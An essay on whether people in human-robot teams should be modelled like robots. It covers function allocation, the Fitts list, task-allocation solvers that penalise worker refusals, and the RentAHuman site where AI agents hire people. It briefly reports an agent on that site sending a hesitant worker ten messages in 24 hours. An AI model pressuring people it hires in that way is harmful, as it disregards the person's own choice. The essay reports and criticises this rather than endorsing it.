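# Should People Be Treated as Components of a Human-Robot System in the Same Way as Robots?

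## What does it mean to treat a person as a component?

A human-robot system is a group of people and robots that work on the same task. Such groups assemble products in factories, and researchers also study them for health care and rescue work. *Evolution of flexible industrial assembly* (2022), a review of factory assembly methods, defines a human-robot team as one or more humans and one or more robots that work together towards common goals, sharing time, space, or both.

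People who plan the work of a human-robot group may find it convenient to describe every member in the same terms: what each can do, how long each takes, what each costs and when each is free. Critics object that a person adapts to the rest of the system, has her own aims and has to answer for what she does. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the planners are claiming when they describe people and robots in the same terms, and they may be claiming several different things.

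Suppose a fitter and a robot arm are assembling a table. Four legs have to go into sockets in the upside-down top, with two bolts each, and then somebody has to turn the table over and check that it stands level. Either the fitter or the arm can place a leg or drive a bolt. Software keeps the list of steps and assigns the next one whenever the fitter or the arm comes free. In this invented example, its records show that the fitter places and bolts a leg in 40 seconds and gets one in 50 wrong, while the arm takes 60 seconds and gets one in 200 wrong. An hour of the fitter's time costs more than an hour of the arm's. The records use the same measures for both, and only the names show that one of them is a person.

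In those records the fitter is a component, a part of a system that engineers describe only by its inputs, outputs, cost and failure rate. Nobody disputes that the fitter has a speed and an error rate, but there is a dispute over whether the description should stop there. A component is interchangeable if another part of the same specification can replace it without changing how the rest of the system works. For example, replacing a bolt with another of the same size and grade does not change how the arm or the fitter works.

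Two kinds of decision determine what the fitter does. The first, function allocation, is the design decision about which functions people perform and which machines perform. The workshop's engineers made it when they laid out the bench and chose to have a person make the final check and the arm lift the finished table. The second, task allocation, assigns a specific step, such as fitting the next leg, to a particular fitter or arm, and software often does this during the work. *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025), a paper on designing robotic work together with workers, describes the key issue in task allocation as "who does what, when, and how". The workshop treats fitter and arm uniformly if it describes both with the same kinds of variables and assigns steps to both by the same rule, such as lowest cost.

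The fitter, the arm and the software make up a joint system, meaning people and machines considered together as one unit that performs a task. A customer who asks how many tables leave the workshop in a day is asking about the joint system. Agency, the capacity to act for one's own reasons, belongs to the fitter, and the records have no column for it. She may leave the third leg until last because she has noticed a hairline crack in it, whereas the arm leaves it until last because the program puts it last.

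### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the workshop should treat the fitter and the arm "in the same way" might mean any of the following.

- The prediction claim: the same kind of model that describes the arm can describe the fitter, well enough to forecast what she will do and how long she will take.
- The design claim: engineers should build the system as if fitter and arm were interchangeable, so that either could take over a step from the other and nothing else would have to change.
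- The standing claim: fitter and arm have the same standing in the system, so that neither has more right than the other to decide or to refuse, and neither is more answerable for the result.

The prediction claim is empirical and can hold to different degrees. Some experimental assembly cells already depend on a modest version of it. In one task from *Learning to Assist* (2026), a person builds a miniature chair while a robot hands over bolts and screwdrivers. The robot has to recognise whether the person intends to assemble the seat or the back so that it can offer the right tool and bolts. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), a person and a robot join four pairs of wire connectors. The person decides the order in which she picks up and aligns the parts, so the robot has to infer that order to push the aligned parts together.

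Suppose the software could predict the fitter's every move as accurately as it predicts the arm's, which is well beyond what those experiments would support. It would then predict that she picks up the third leg, sees the crack and puts the leg aside. She would still have a reason for refusing to fit it, and we could still ask whether she had the right to refuse. If the arm stopped at the same leg, workshop staff would log a fault and call a technician.

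Or suppose that nobody notices the crack, the leg gives way and the table injures a customer. An investigator can ask the fitter why she used that leg. She is accountable, which means she must explain the outcome and bear its consequences, which may include losing pay or her job. She can be accountable without deserving blame, for example if the software gave her no time to look. The investigator can read the arm's log, but the arm has no obligation to explain the injury and no pay or job to lose. Better forecasts don't reduce any of these differences between the fitter and the arm, because none of them is a difference in predictability.

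One can therefore accept the prediction claim and reject the standing claim without contradiction. To derive the second from the first, one must also assume that a member's standing depends only on what it does in the system. Timing data cannot establish that assumption, so anyone defending it would need a different argument.

The design claim also needs an extra premise, but a different one. Equal times and error rates make two workers interchangeable only if those numbers capture everything the rest of the system relies on. Suppose the fitter also steadies the table top whenever the arm jolts it. If she were replaced by a second arm that matched her speed and error rate but didn't steady the table top, the first arm's work would get worse, even though the recorded times and error rates for her job would stay the same.

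*Stress Propagation in Human-Robot Teams Based on Computational Logic Model* (2022) applies the design claim to first-responder teams. A robot that detects stress in a human teammate reports it to control and asks to continue the mission with another, unstressed human. This need not be callous, since an exhausted rescuer may need relief. But the procedure treats the rescuer much like a machine part that is replaced when it no longer meets specifications, and the robot itself requests the replacement.

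People and robots can also be given equal standing by raising the status of the machine. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), a real team forms only when the human operators accept the autonomous agent as a full and legitimate member and no longer as a support tool. This condition concerns only the operators' attitudes. The fitter might come to regard the arm as a colleague, but the investigator could still question only the fitter.

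The two claims are harder to keep apart in practice than on paper. Allocation software can weigh only what its model contains, so if the model describes a fitter only by time and cost, the software will assign her work on that basis alone. Similarly, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that any machine can respond properly only to the inputs its designers defined. The designers therefore have to picture the user as a machine too, with a limited set of responses, and a menu then restricts the user to that set. If they are right, a description adopted for prediction tends to turn into a design that makes the description true. This is a good reason to watch the step from prediction to design, but it does not show that the two claims are the same.

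### Where the component view came from

The comparison of people with machines is far older than robots. Hollnagel and Dekker mention Julien Offray de La Mettrie's 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*, and earlier cases. In the organisation of work, the comparison is most associated with scientific management, the programme of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. In Hollnagel and Dekker's summary, managers should analyse each task to find the most efficient way of doing it, select workers who match its requirements, train them to do only that, and secure compliance through pay. A worker selected and trained to a specification is close to an interchangeable part. Taylor intended the programme to benefit each employee as well as the employer. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that management should aim for the maximum prosperity of both, which included developing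 each man to his greatest efficiency. But he also wrote that the man had come first in the past and that the system must come first in the future.

The vocabulary of components dates from the human engineering of the 1940s and 1950s. During the Second World War, psychologists at Cambridge, Harvard and elsewhere studied how people used gunsights, radar screens and cockpits. Paul Fitts, who headed the psychology branch of the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, later summarised the results. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) treated the operator as "a link in a control system" and combined human and mechanical errors in one formula. If the errors of the parts are unrelated, the square of the system's total error is the sum of the squares of the parts' errors. If the machines contribute an error of 10 and the people an error of 50, the total is √(10² + 50²), or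 about 51. Perfect machines would only reduce it to 50, a gain of 2 per cent, so a designer who wants a more accurate system should work on reducing human error.

This result shows how a common description can be useful, since the formula works the same way whichever part is the person. Fitts stated that if the errors are correlated, the sum needs another term for the correlation. In the workshop they very likely are. If the arm sets a bracket slightly to the left and the fitter shifts the leg to suit, her deviations depend on the arm's and partly cancel them. With a correlation of −0.5 (again an invented figure), the same 10 and 50 would combine to about 46. The formula can account for a person who compensates for the machine, but only if somebody has measured how the two behave together, because separate specifications of each don't give the correlation.

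Two years later, ten psychologists led by Fitts advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked which functions human operators should perform and which "machine elements" should. Their comparison of the two became known as the Fitts list. The foreword includes a warning from one reviewer, T. Gordon, that a human's output, unlike a machine's, is not always simply a function of the input, and that human engineering must not rely exclusively on the machine model. The psychologists also wanted human tasks to be active and intrinsically interesting, because alertness and efficiency would otherwise suffer. The same kind of reason could justify maintaining a machine, but the recommendation still protects the operator.

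Hollnagel and Dekker tell this history more harshly, but they misattribute a quotation. They quote Fitts as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", and take this as the founding programme of the field. The words are from Dupin, who wrote a textbook of applied mechanics in the early nineteenth century. Morris Viteles, the chairman of the supervising committee, quoted them in the foreword to illustrate an outlook that psychologists had begun to abandon, and contrasted it with the principle that "machines should be made for men". The correction matters more for Fitts's reputation than for the argument, because Fitts and colleagues did compare operators with machines function by function, and rated people as more fallible at specific functions.

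### Who holds the view now

Today the component view is mostly a working habit among people who plan for mixed teams. *Human-Robot Teams in Entertainment and Other Everyday Scenarios* (2009) states it unusually plainly, describing the problem as coordinating "many heterogeneous unreliable agents", including humans, robots and sensor networks. More recent versions add qualifications. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, written for researchers who study systems of many interacting software agents and robots, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) say that in purely multi-agent terms a human is another agent. They immediately add that humans have their own particular constraints and capabilities, and they treat a person's role, such as supervisor, peer or bystander, as part of what determines her accountability. They make the prediction claim with reservations and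 do not address the standing claim.

Others describe people and robots in the same terms but do not treat them as interchangeable. *Evolution of flexible industrial assembly* names capability and adaptability as the fundamental properties of any team member, but says that machines are there to assist people and cannot replace them. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, object that allocation software typically assigns tasks to the person as well as the robot, which limits the person's initiative. Their system follows the person's activity by camera and assigns work only to the robot. In the workshop, a fitter would pick up whichever leg she liked, and the robot arm would work around her.

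It is hard to tell how widely practitioners share such reservations. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey that asked experts whether humans and autonomous teammates should have interchangeable roles in a training environment. The answers averaged 2.5 on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, slightly towards disagreement if the scale ran from one to five. Only twelve people answered, and the question was limited to training, so the survey is very weak evidence of what practitioners think in general.

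The most thorough rejection comes from safety and human-factors researchers such as Hollnagel and Dekker. They hold that substitution generally works only where parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably, and that the variability engineers try to remove from human work keeps most systems running. They object chiefly to the design claim, not to describing people and machines in the same terms for a limited purpose. Erik Hollnagel has used such a description himself. He and Lind defined the problem of controlling a process without regard to whether a human, a machine or both together make the decisions, though they remarked that sharing responsibility for decisions between person and machine raises philosophical problems of its own.

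## How do engineers plan for people and robots in one model?

Engineers often describe people and robots in the same terms so that team members as different as a paramedic, a search robot and a program that drives a fire truck can ask one another for help. If programmers wrote separate rules for every pairing, four kinds of team member would need six sets of rules, and ten kinds would need 45. With a shared description, each kind needs only one connection to it. Software can also use the description to compare members when it assigns work.

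### A proxy for every member

In 2002 a group at the University of Southern California tried this approach on disaster response. *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, by Scerri, Johnson and colleagues, describes teams of robots, people and software agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) responding to an earthquake. In the scenario, agents drive fire trucks around a simulated city, a human plays the fire chief, and a real robot and a real paramedic search a building for trapped civilians. Every member has a proxy, a small program that handles routine coordination for that member. The paramedic carries hers on a handheld computer. Proxies notify one another when a plan is complete, for example, and look for a substitute when a member fails or has too much to do.

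The team's plan specifies the capabilities its members need, but not whether they are people or machines. The plan for a fire requires three to six members that can fight fires, and the same member must travel to the fire and put it out.

Each proxy has five modules, for communication, coordination, state, adjustable autonomy and the interface with the team member. Suppose the robot finds an injured man it can't help, and its proxy offers the job to the paramedic. Her proxy's communication module receives the offer. The coordination module processes it in terms of roles and capabilities, using information stored in the state module. The adjustable-autonomy module determines whether the proxy can answer the offer for her or has to ask her. If it has to ask, the interface module asks her and returns her answer.

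The modules hide their details from one another. The coordination module has figures for the bandwidth and cost of a message, but no information about whether the link is wired or wireless. The adjustable-autonomy module has figures for the cost of contacting the member and the probability of a reply. As Scerri and colleagues point out, it has no information about how the interface gets that reply, which could involve analysing a person's emotional reaction or directly altering a robot's memory. At this level, the paramedic and the robot differ only in such numbers. The cost of contact is high for the paramedic and low for the robot. The robot nearly always replies, but the paramedic may not answer while she is bandaging someone.

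Earlier versions of the proxies gave a job to the first volunteer, who might not be the best choice, or held auctions, which took too many messages in a large team. The new design allocates roles in three layers. First, a simple rule in the plan assigns the job, such as to the paramedic who finds the patient or to the closest capable member. Whoever holds the job can then try to pass it on. The robot might give its patient to a paramedic and take over her search of another part of the building. If several patients turn up at once and the same few paramedics receive all the requests, the proxies can hand the whole group of jobs to a command centre, which might assign them so that each paramedic travels as little as possible. Paramedics can still swap patients afterwards if one of them lacks the right equipment.

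The plan says what to achieve and leaves members free to do their part as they see fit, so people don't have to behave like machines. Scerri and colleagues expected that people would be uncomfortable in such teams without a lot of freedom. In their example, a firefighter must be able to turn down a particular fire because of a limitation that her proxy has no record of. But the proxy can also accept or decline a role without asking her, so how much say she has depends partly on a calculation of whether asking is worth the trouble.

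There is little evidence that the design works. At the time of the report, one human fire chief had worked with up to ten simulated trucks, and the group had not yet added the robots or the people with handheld computers. The report gives no measurements of team performance. A year later, in *Team Oriented Programming and Proxy Agents*, Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues (2003) presented a new generation of proxies, called Machinetta, because the old ones had proved limited in larger teams and harder settings.

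### Assigning work by optimisation

In a factory cell, one computer can track every person and robot, so software can calculate who does each job instead of leaving members to pass jobs around. Engineers call this problem multi-agent task allocation. *A Unified Architecture for Dynamic Role Allocation and Collaborative Task Planning* (Lamon, Fusaro and colleagues, 2023) offers a detailed solution that models both people and robots as "workers".

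Calculating the best plan for a whole job quickly becomes impractical. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to divide 19 actions between two workers, even without counting the possible orders. Lamon and colleagues avoid this calculation by assigning only actions that a worker could start now. They find these actions with a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that programmers normally use to control a single robot. A signal travels repeatedly from the root through the branches, and each node returns "running", "success" or "failure". A sequence node starts a branch only after the previous one has succeeded, while a parallel node starts several branches together.

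In the workshop from the previous section, a sequence node would require each leg to be placed before it is fastened. A parallel node would let work on the four legs proceed independently, and another sequence node would delay turning the table over until all four were attached. The tree describes the job rather than the behaviour of any one robot, so it stays the same whoever does the work.

The software then assigns the open actions by solving a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all weighted sums, and some of the variables have to be whole numbers. Here each pairing of a worker i with an action j has a yes-or-no variable, x_ij, which is 1 if the worker gets the action and 0 if not. The solver looks for the values that minimise

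Σ (c_ij + ψ_ij + Ξ_i) · x_ij

In this sum c_ij is the cost of having worker i do action j, ψ_ij is a penalty for the worker's past refusals of that action, and Ξ_i is a penalty if the worker is busy. The cost c_ij may be just the time the action takes, or it can also include physical strain or other factors.

The constraints rule out assignments that make no sense:

- x_ij is 0 if the worker cannot do the action.
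- No worker gets more than one action at a time, and no action goes to more than one worker, unless a pair does it together.
- The solver can't save money by leaving everyone idle. If there are at least as many workers as open actions, it has to assign every action, and otherwise it has to use every worker.
- An optional budget limits the total time or effort that the solver may demand.

The penalty for being busy shrinks as a worker nears the end of the current action. Waiting a few seconds for a suitable worker can therefore carry a lower penalty than using an unsuitable one who is free. The program also treats each pair of workers as a candidate with its own penalty. Two people and a robot make six candidates for each action, three single workers and three pairs.

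Suppose one leg of the table is already in its socket and needs fastening, while another needs placing. The costs below are invented, and each combines time, pay and the risk of errors into one number.

| | Fasten | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter | 20 | 30 |
| Robot arm | 40 | 35 |

If the fitter fastens and the arm places, the total is 20 + 35 = 55. If they swap tasks, the total is 30 + 40 = 70, so the solver assigns fastening to the fitter and placing to the arm.

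The fitter is better at both actions, so a rule that gave each action to whoever does it best would leave the arm idle. The arm gets the placing because its disadvantage there is only 5, compared with 20 for fastening. Economists call this comparative advantage. In Lamon and colleagues' assembly test, the robot was slower than the person at every action that either could do alone, but it still got seven of the 19 actions.

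I think this is the best argument for uniform treatment, because the calculation requires the costs of the fitter and the arm to be in the same units. A function-by-function comparison like the Fitts list can't give this answer, which depends on what else needs doing at the moment.

To simplify the calculation, Lamon and colleagues assume that the cost of a worker's action doesn't depend on what the other workers are doing. If the fitter steadies the table top whenever the arm jolts it, that assumption is false, and the solver will undervalue her contribution. Adding pairs as candidates helps in some cases. In the assembly test, mounting the last part of the table took the person 25 seconds alone and 15 with the robot, and the solver chose the pair. But a pair's cost covers only an action that both perform together, so it leaves out any help the fitter gives while assigned to another action.

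### When the person refuses

*An Integrated Dynamic Method for Allocating Roles and Planning Tasks* (Fusaro, Lamon and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the system, in which the software simply assigned the person an action. In the 2023 version, the worker wears an augmented-reality headset that displays the proposed action with two buttons, Accept and Cancel.

When a worker presses Cancel, the software adds a penalty for assigning her that action and solves the program again. The new solution may give the action to the robot, another person, or the same worker. If the same worker gets it again, the software sends it to her without negotiation.

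In the example, the result depends on the size of the penalty for refusing to fasten:

| Penalty | Fitter fastens, arm places | Arm fastens, fitter places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 70 | Fitter fastens |
| 10 | 65 | 70 | Fitter still fastens |
| 20 | 75 | 70 | The tasks swap |

Lamon and colleagues calculate the penalty by dividing the number of times the worker has refused the action by the number of times the software has proposed it to her, then multiplying by her highest cost for any action. The fitter's highest cost is 30, so if she refuses the first proposal, the penalty is 30 and the tasks swap (85 against 70).

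If the workshop carries the counts over from one table to the next, one refusal in three proposals gives a penalty of 10 and two in three give 20, the two cases in the table. Oddly, a fitter who nearly always accepts and then objects once, perhaps for a very good reason, is ordered to do the task anyway, while one who objects most of the time gets her way.

A refusal also achieves little if the alternatives are bad enough. If the figure for fastening by the arm were 60 instead of 40, the swap would total 90. The task would then stay with the fitter, because that total would be lower, at 85, even with the full penalty. In the assembly test, only the person could do two of the 19 actions, so under these rules, refusing one of them could delay it but not avoid it.

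The worker can't explain a refusal with only two buttons, so the program handles every refusal alike. If the fitter refused to fasten a leg because she had seen a crack in it, a swap would have the arm fasten the cracked leg. Engineers could make refusals binding by setting x_ij to 0 for that worker and action. The program might then have no solution when nobody else can do the action, and the job would stop until somebody fixed the problem. Both rules are mathematically possible, so the mathematics doesn't determine what a refusal should do.

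### How well the allocator works

Lamon and colleagues compared their method with an established one that searches a graph of possible assembly sequences. The graph search took about 24 hours with three workers and more than 16 actions. They report that their own method solves problems with up to 50 actions and 20 workers within a second. That claim seems to combine two sets of results, because the tests they describe increased the two numbers separately. The runs with up to 101 actions had four workers, and the runs with growing teams had 12 actions. The method is fast partly because it considers only the actions that are available now. Its plan for the whole job may therefore not be the best one, but a decent plan within a second is more useful to a factory than a perfect plan a day later.

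In the physical test, a person and a robot arm built a small table-like frame from aluminium profiles with magnetic joints. Each action was scored by its average time in seconds over ten trials. The person refused to insert one of the parts, an action that scored 20 for the person and 34 for the robot. The penalty formula then raised the person's score to 46, so the action went to the robot, which now had the lower score.

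The same program can also account for things that matter only to people. Working within a metre of a robot can be stressful, so in another run Lamon and colleagues raised the robot's cost for actions close to the person. The average distance between them grew from 0.9 to 1.21 metres, and the share of time they spent less than a metre apart fell from 49.2 to 17.4 per cent. The job took 207 seconds instead of 169. Each version was run only once, with one person, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show that changing only the costs can make the planner trade speed for a person's comfort.

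Twenty-five people then built the frame in three ways: alone with paper instructions, alone with the headset, and with both headset and robot. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and so on. They reported significantly lower overall workload with the robot and headset than with paper instructions. On average, they agreed that the robot adapted to their decisions and that they could delegate actions to it, and disagreed that they would rather do the job alone.

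So people can be comfortable working under an allocator, at least for the few minutes it takes to build a small frame. It is less clear that the allocator made them comfortable. Nobody worked with the robot under a fixed plan or under an allocator that didn't allow refusals, so the study can't separate the effects of the software, the headset and the robot's help.

### Fatigue, ergonomics and preference

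A person's costs change during a shift. Lippi and Marino (2021), in *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Formulation for Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, update them after every task. If a person takes 10 per cent longer than planned, the software raises that person's expected times for all tasks of the same kind by 10 per cent. It makes a new plan if the old one is no longer feasible or if its expected cost has changed by more than a threshold, which was 15 per cent in their simulations. It doesn't replan after every change, partly because frequent switching between tasks is itself mentally tiring. In 50 simulated runs, replanning reduced the average cost from 2.62 to 0.91, although the simulations used random noise in place of real fatigue.

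Lippi and Marino also give people and robots different roles within the common model. A person can perform or supervise a task, but a constraint bars robots from supervising. In their simulated assembly, every task needed a quality score of at least 0.8, and one of the two robots scored only 0.7 at placing cubes. The solver therefore assigned the person to supervise that robot's placement of four cubes, and the person repositioned one of them.

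The objective treats people and robots more alike than the constraints do. It adds up time, quality and workload, with the workloads of people and robots in the same sum. Placing a cube adds a workload of 0.5 for a robot and 1 for the person. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and the solver can't determine whose preferences they should reflect.

More recent work measures physical strain more directly. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that tracks a worker's movements and estimates her fatigue from the energy she uses. When her fatigue passes a safe limit, the system shifts tasks to the robot until she recovers. Another method estimates fatigue separately for different joints and picks tasks that spare the tired ones. Some work, such as moving a heavy object together, can't be divided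 into separate tasks. In that case, the robot can follow the person's lead at first and take on more of the effort as electrical signals from her shoulder muscles show that she is tiring.

If the program treats fatigue as a penalty to weigh against time, a large enough saving in time can justify any amount of fatigue, whereas a limit on fatigue holds however much time the factory would save by exceeding it. Merlo and colleagues describe allocators that use both, balancing productivity against well-being while keeping mental or physiological stress within safe bounds. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) extends this work to prefabricated construction, with models of the strain that workers perceive.

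With several people on a team, the planner also has to divide the strain among them. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) discusses scheduling with a separate fatigue model for each worker, which can minimise either the whole team's fatigue or one individual's. The aim was partly to share work fairly, but the review notes that someone then has to define a fair share. Minimising the team's total fatigue could mean giving all the heavy lifting to a worker who tires slowly, and she might reasonably object.

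Preferences are harder to model than fatigue because a shoulder sensor can't measure them. Lamon and colleagues infer them from refusals, which is crude but gives the worker's wishes some weight. Merlo and colleagues avoid the problem because their software never directs the worker, so she shows her preferences by what she starts on.

### Software that hires people

RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026, applies a similar description to hiring. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani created the site, on which AI agents hire people for physical work. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, people post their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent connects to the site through a programming interface, searches by location, skills, availability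 and price, then assigns a task and pays for it. Tasks include collecting packages, photographing places and attending meetings.

An allocator could use much the same fields. In Y Combinator's company profile *RentAHuman*, Liteplo describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An API endpoint is an address to which one program sends a request to get a result from another, so Liteplo is describing people as components, in software terms.

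The service may not fully live up to the description. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000 people had signed up but only 81 agents were posting jobs. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on the site and earned nothing. When he hesitated over a delivery job, an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Qazinform adds that people often seem to set up the tasks themselves, so it's unclear how independently the agents act.

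The best data on the listings come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit of 981 advertised tasks, all but one from RentAHuman. The audit recorded the evidence workers had to provide for each task, such as proof of location, and found 154 different combinations of requirements. Among listings from accounts that the site labels as agents or bots, 75.0 per cent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent of those from accounts labelled as human. Because this measure combines physical action with monitoring, the difference might mean that agents monitor the people they hire more closely, or only that they post more physical tasks. The share of listings with the heaviest proof requirements did not clearly differ between the two groups.

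## Why do critics say a person cannot be swapped for a machine?

Allocation software and the hiring site both compare workers by their recorded figures. Engineers have compared people with machines in a similar way since the Fitts list appeared in 1951, and much of the criticism of the component view began as criticism of that list. Most of these critics argue that a person's recorded speed and error rate become unreliable once a machine takes over part of the work, because the person's remaining work also changes.

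### The Fitts list and its rule

In advice on air traffic control, Fitts and colleagues listed six abilities in which people seemed better than the machines of the day and five in which the machines seemed better. The rows below don't form pairs.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
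| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries were supported by measurements. A person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, but disoriented pilots who suddenly got a view of their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would have taken. Fitts and colleagues were less sure about overload and left it off the list. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and people who knew them believed human operators would have got at least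 some calls through. Research was still needed to establish whether people generally handle overload better than machines.

Readers usually take a simple rule from the Fitts list, that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), a defence of the list against its critics, calls this the literal interpretation. Fitts and colleagues were more cautious. They called their comparisons a starting point, warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do, and noted that a designer would also have to consider costs, training and maintenance. In 1962 Fitts described the effort of making the list as "trivial and somewhat misleading". Practitioners kept using it anyway, and a 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou described the list and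 its variants as still the most widely used method of function allocation.

Under the rule, the arm in the workshop would do the bolting, which is repetitive, and the fitter would do the final check, which takes judgement. An engineer who applies the rule considers one function at a time, and so never has to ask whether the fitter will check a table less well when she hasn't bolted it herself.

### Jordan's objection to the comparison

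In 1963 Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct, and objected to comparing people with machines at all. De Winter and Dodou set out the argument from his article and from later critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe what the person does in terms that also fit machines.
2. Once engineers have such a description, they can generally build a machine that meets it more efficiently than the person does.
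3. So a machine can replace any person who is comparable to it, and designers will try to "design the man out of the system".

Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary. He argued that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility.

The third step is weaker than it looks. In the allocation example, the fitter's invented costs were 20 for fastening a leg and 30 for placing one. Suppose engineers improve the arm until its costs are 15 and 20, so that it is better at both tasks. If the fitter fastens and the arm places, the total is 20 + 20 = 40. If they swap, it is 15 + 30 = 45. An allocator with these two workers would therefore still give the fitter the fastening. She loses it only if the workshop can get a second arm with the same costs, which lowers the total to 15 + 20 = 35. That may be little comfort to her if arms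 are cheap, but she would then lose the job because of the price of arms. Describing her in the same terms as an arm would not be enough to cause that.

De Winter and Dodou offer a different reply, that the list explicitly recognises uniquely human abilities that nobody can describe mechanistically, such as inductive reasoning, which means forming a general principle from many particular observations. This reply has become hard to defend, and Fitts had in effect abandoned it by 1962. He wrote then that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could presumably build a device to do the same, so failure to build one only shows our ignorance of psychology. De Winter and Dodou quote that passage and acknowledge that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers.

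Jordan's own proposal has the same problem. De Winter and Dodou point out that his contrast between flexible people and consistent machines is a shortened Fitts list. If machines become flexible, the contrast will disappear, and designers will need another reason to call people and machines complementary.

### The substitution myth

Other critics don't rely on any ability that only people have. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, describes a persistent assumption that a machine can take over a person's function and improve the results while the rest of the system stays the same. He calls this the substitution myth and says it is empirically wrong, because a bigger role for the machine changes the roles of the people around it and how they work together.

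Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, apply the point to function allocation. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They argue that designers cannot make progress by deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think the more pressing question is "How do we make them get along together?"

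Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from a 1996 study of operating theatres, where anaesthetic teams had new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to set up the display before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and opened that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time. The new equipment created this work, so a designer who had compared how well a person and a machine "monitor blood pressure" would have missed it.

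Woods also argues that when a new technology creates slack, people use it to demand more or faster work. He calls this the law of stretched systems. He quotes a review of military technology in the Gulf War, which found that equipment meant to ease operators' work almost always led commanders to ask more of them. In the workshop, a faster arm might save ten minutes a table, and the manager might respond by raising the daily quota. The fitter would then have less time for each final check, so the error rate the software had recorded for her checks would be out of date.

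"Law" is a strong word for this, because the evidence is mostly observations of particular workplaces, and researchers who study accidents and clumsy equipment are likely to see fewer of the cases in which automation caused no trouble. But the argument against the list depends only on a more modest claim, that a designer cannot predict the effect of automating a function just by comparing how well a person and a machine perform it. The operating theatre is a good example of this.

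Critics of this position mainly complain that it leaves designers without an answer. A workshop owner who has heard that "who does what" is the wrong question still has to decide whether to buy a robot arm. De Winter and Dodou say that theories of complementarity offer broad insight but don't say whether to automate a given function, and that researchers can hardly test them. They cite Lintern, who thinks that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation, and Sheridan, who notes that researchers have yet to work out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls allocation critical to defining a system's architecture and says that researchers have made little progress on it in more than 60 years.

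This is a fair complaint about what Dekker and Woods offered in 2002, though others have since tried to supply the detail, with an "un-Fitts list" and with methods for charting interdependence. But de Winter and Dodou are poorly placed to make it, because they defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains allocation decisions designers have already made, and they say outright that it isn't meant to guide engineering. So the Fitts list doesn't help the workshop owner decide what to buy either. They may well be right that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. But a theory can accurately predict poor decisions, and Dekker and Woods were objecting to the results of the decisions.

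### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described in detail how the remaining work changes. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Most of her ironies would apply to the fitter if the workshop bought a machine that places and bolts every leg, and the fitter's job became watching it and taking over when it fails.

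Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to eliminate her, but leave her the tasks they can't think how to automate. The tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping her do them. In the workshop, the tasks would include whatever has to be done when the machine stops with a leg half fastened.

By the time the fitter has to take over, she may have lost the skill to do so. Bainbridge reports that experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot the target in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who was experienced before the automation may be inexperienced after some time spent monitoring. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to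 know the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

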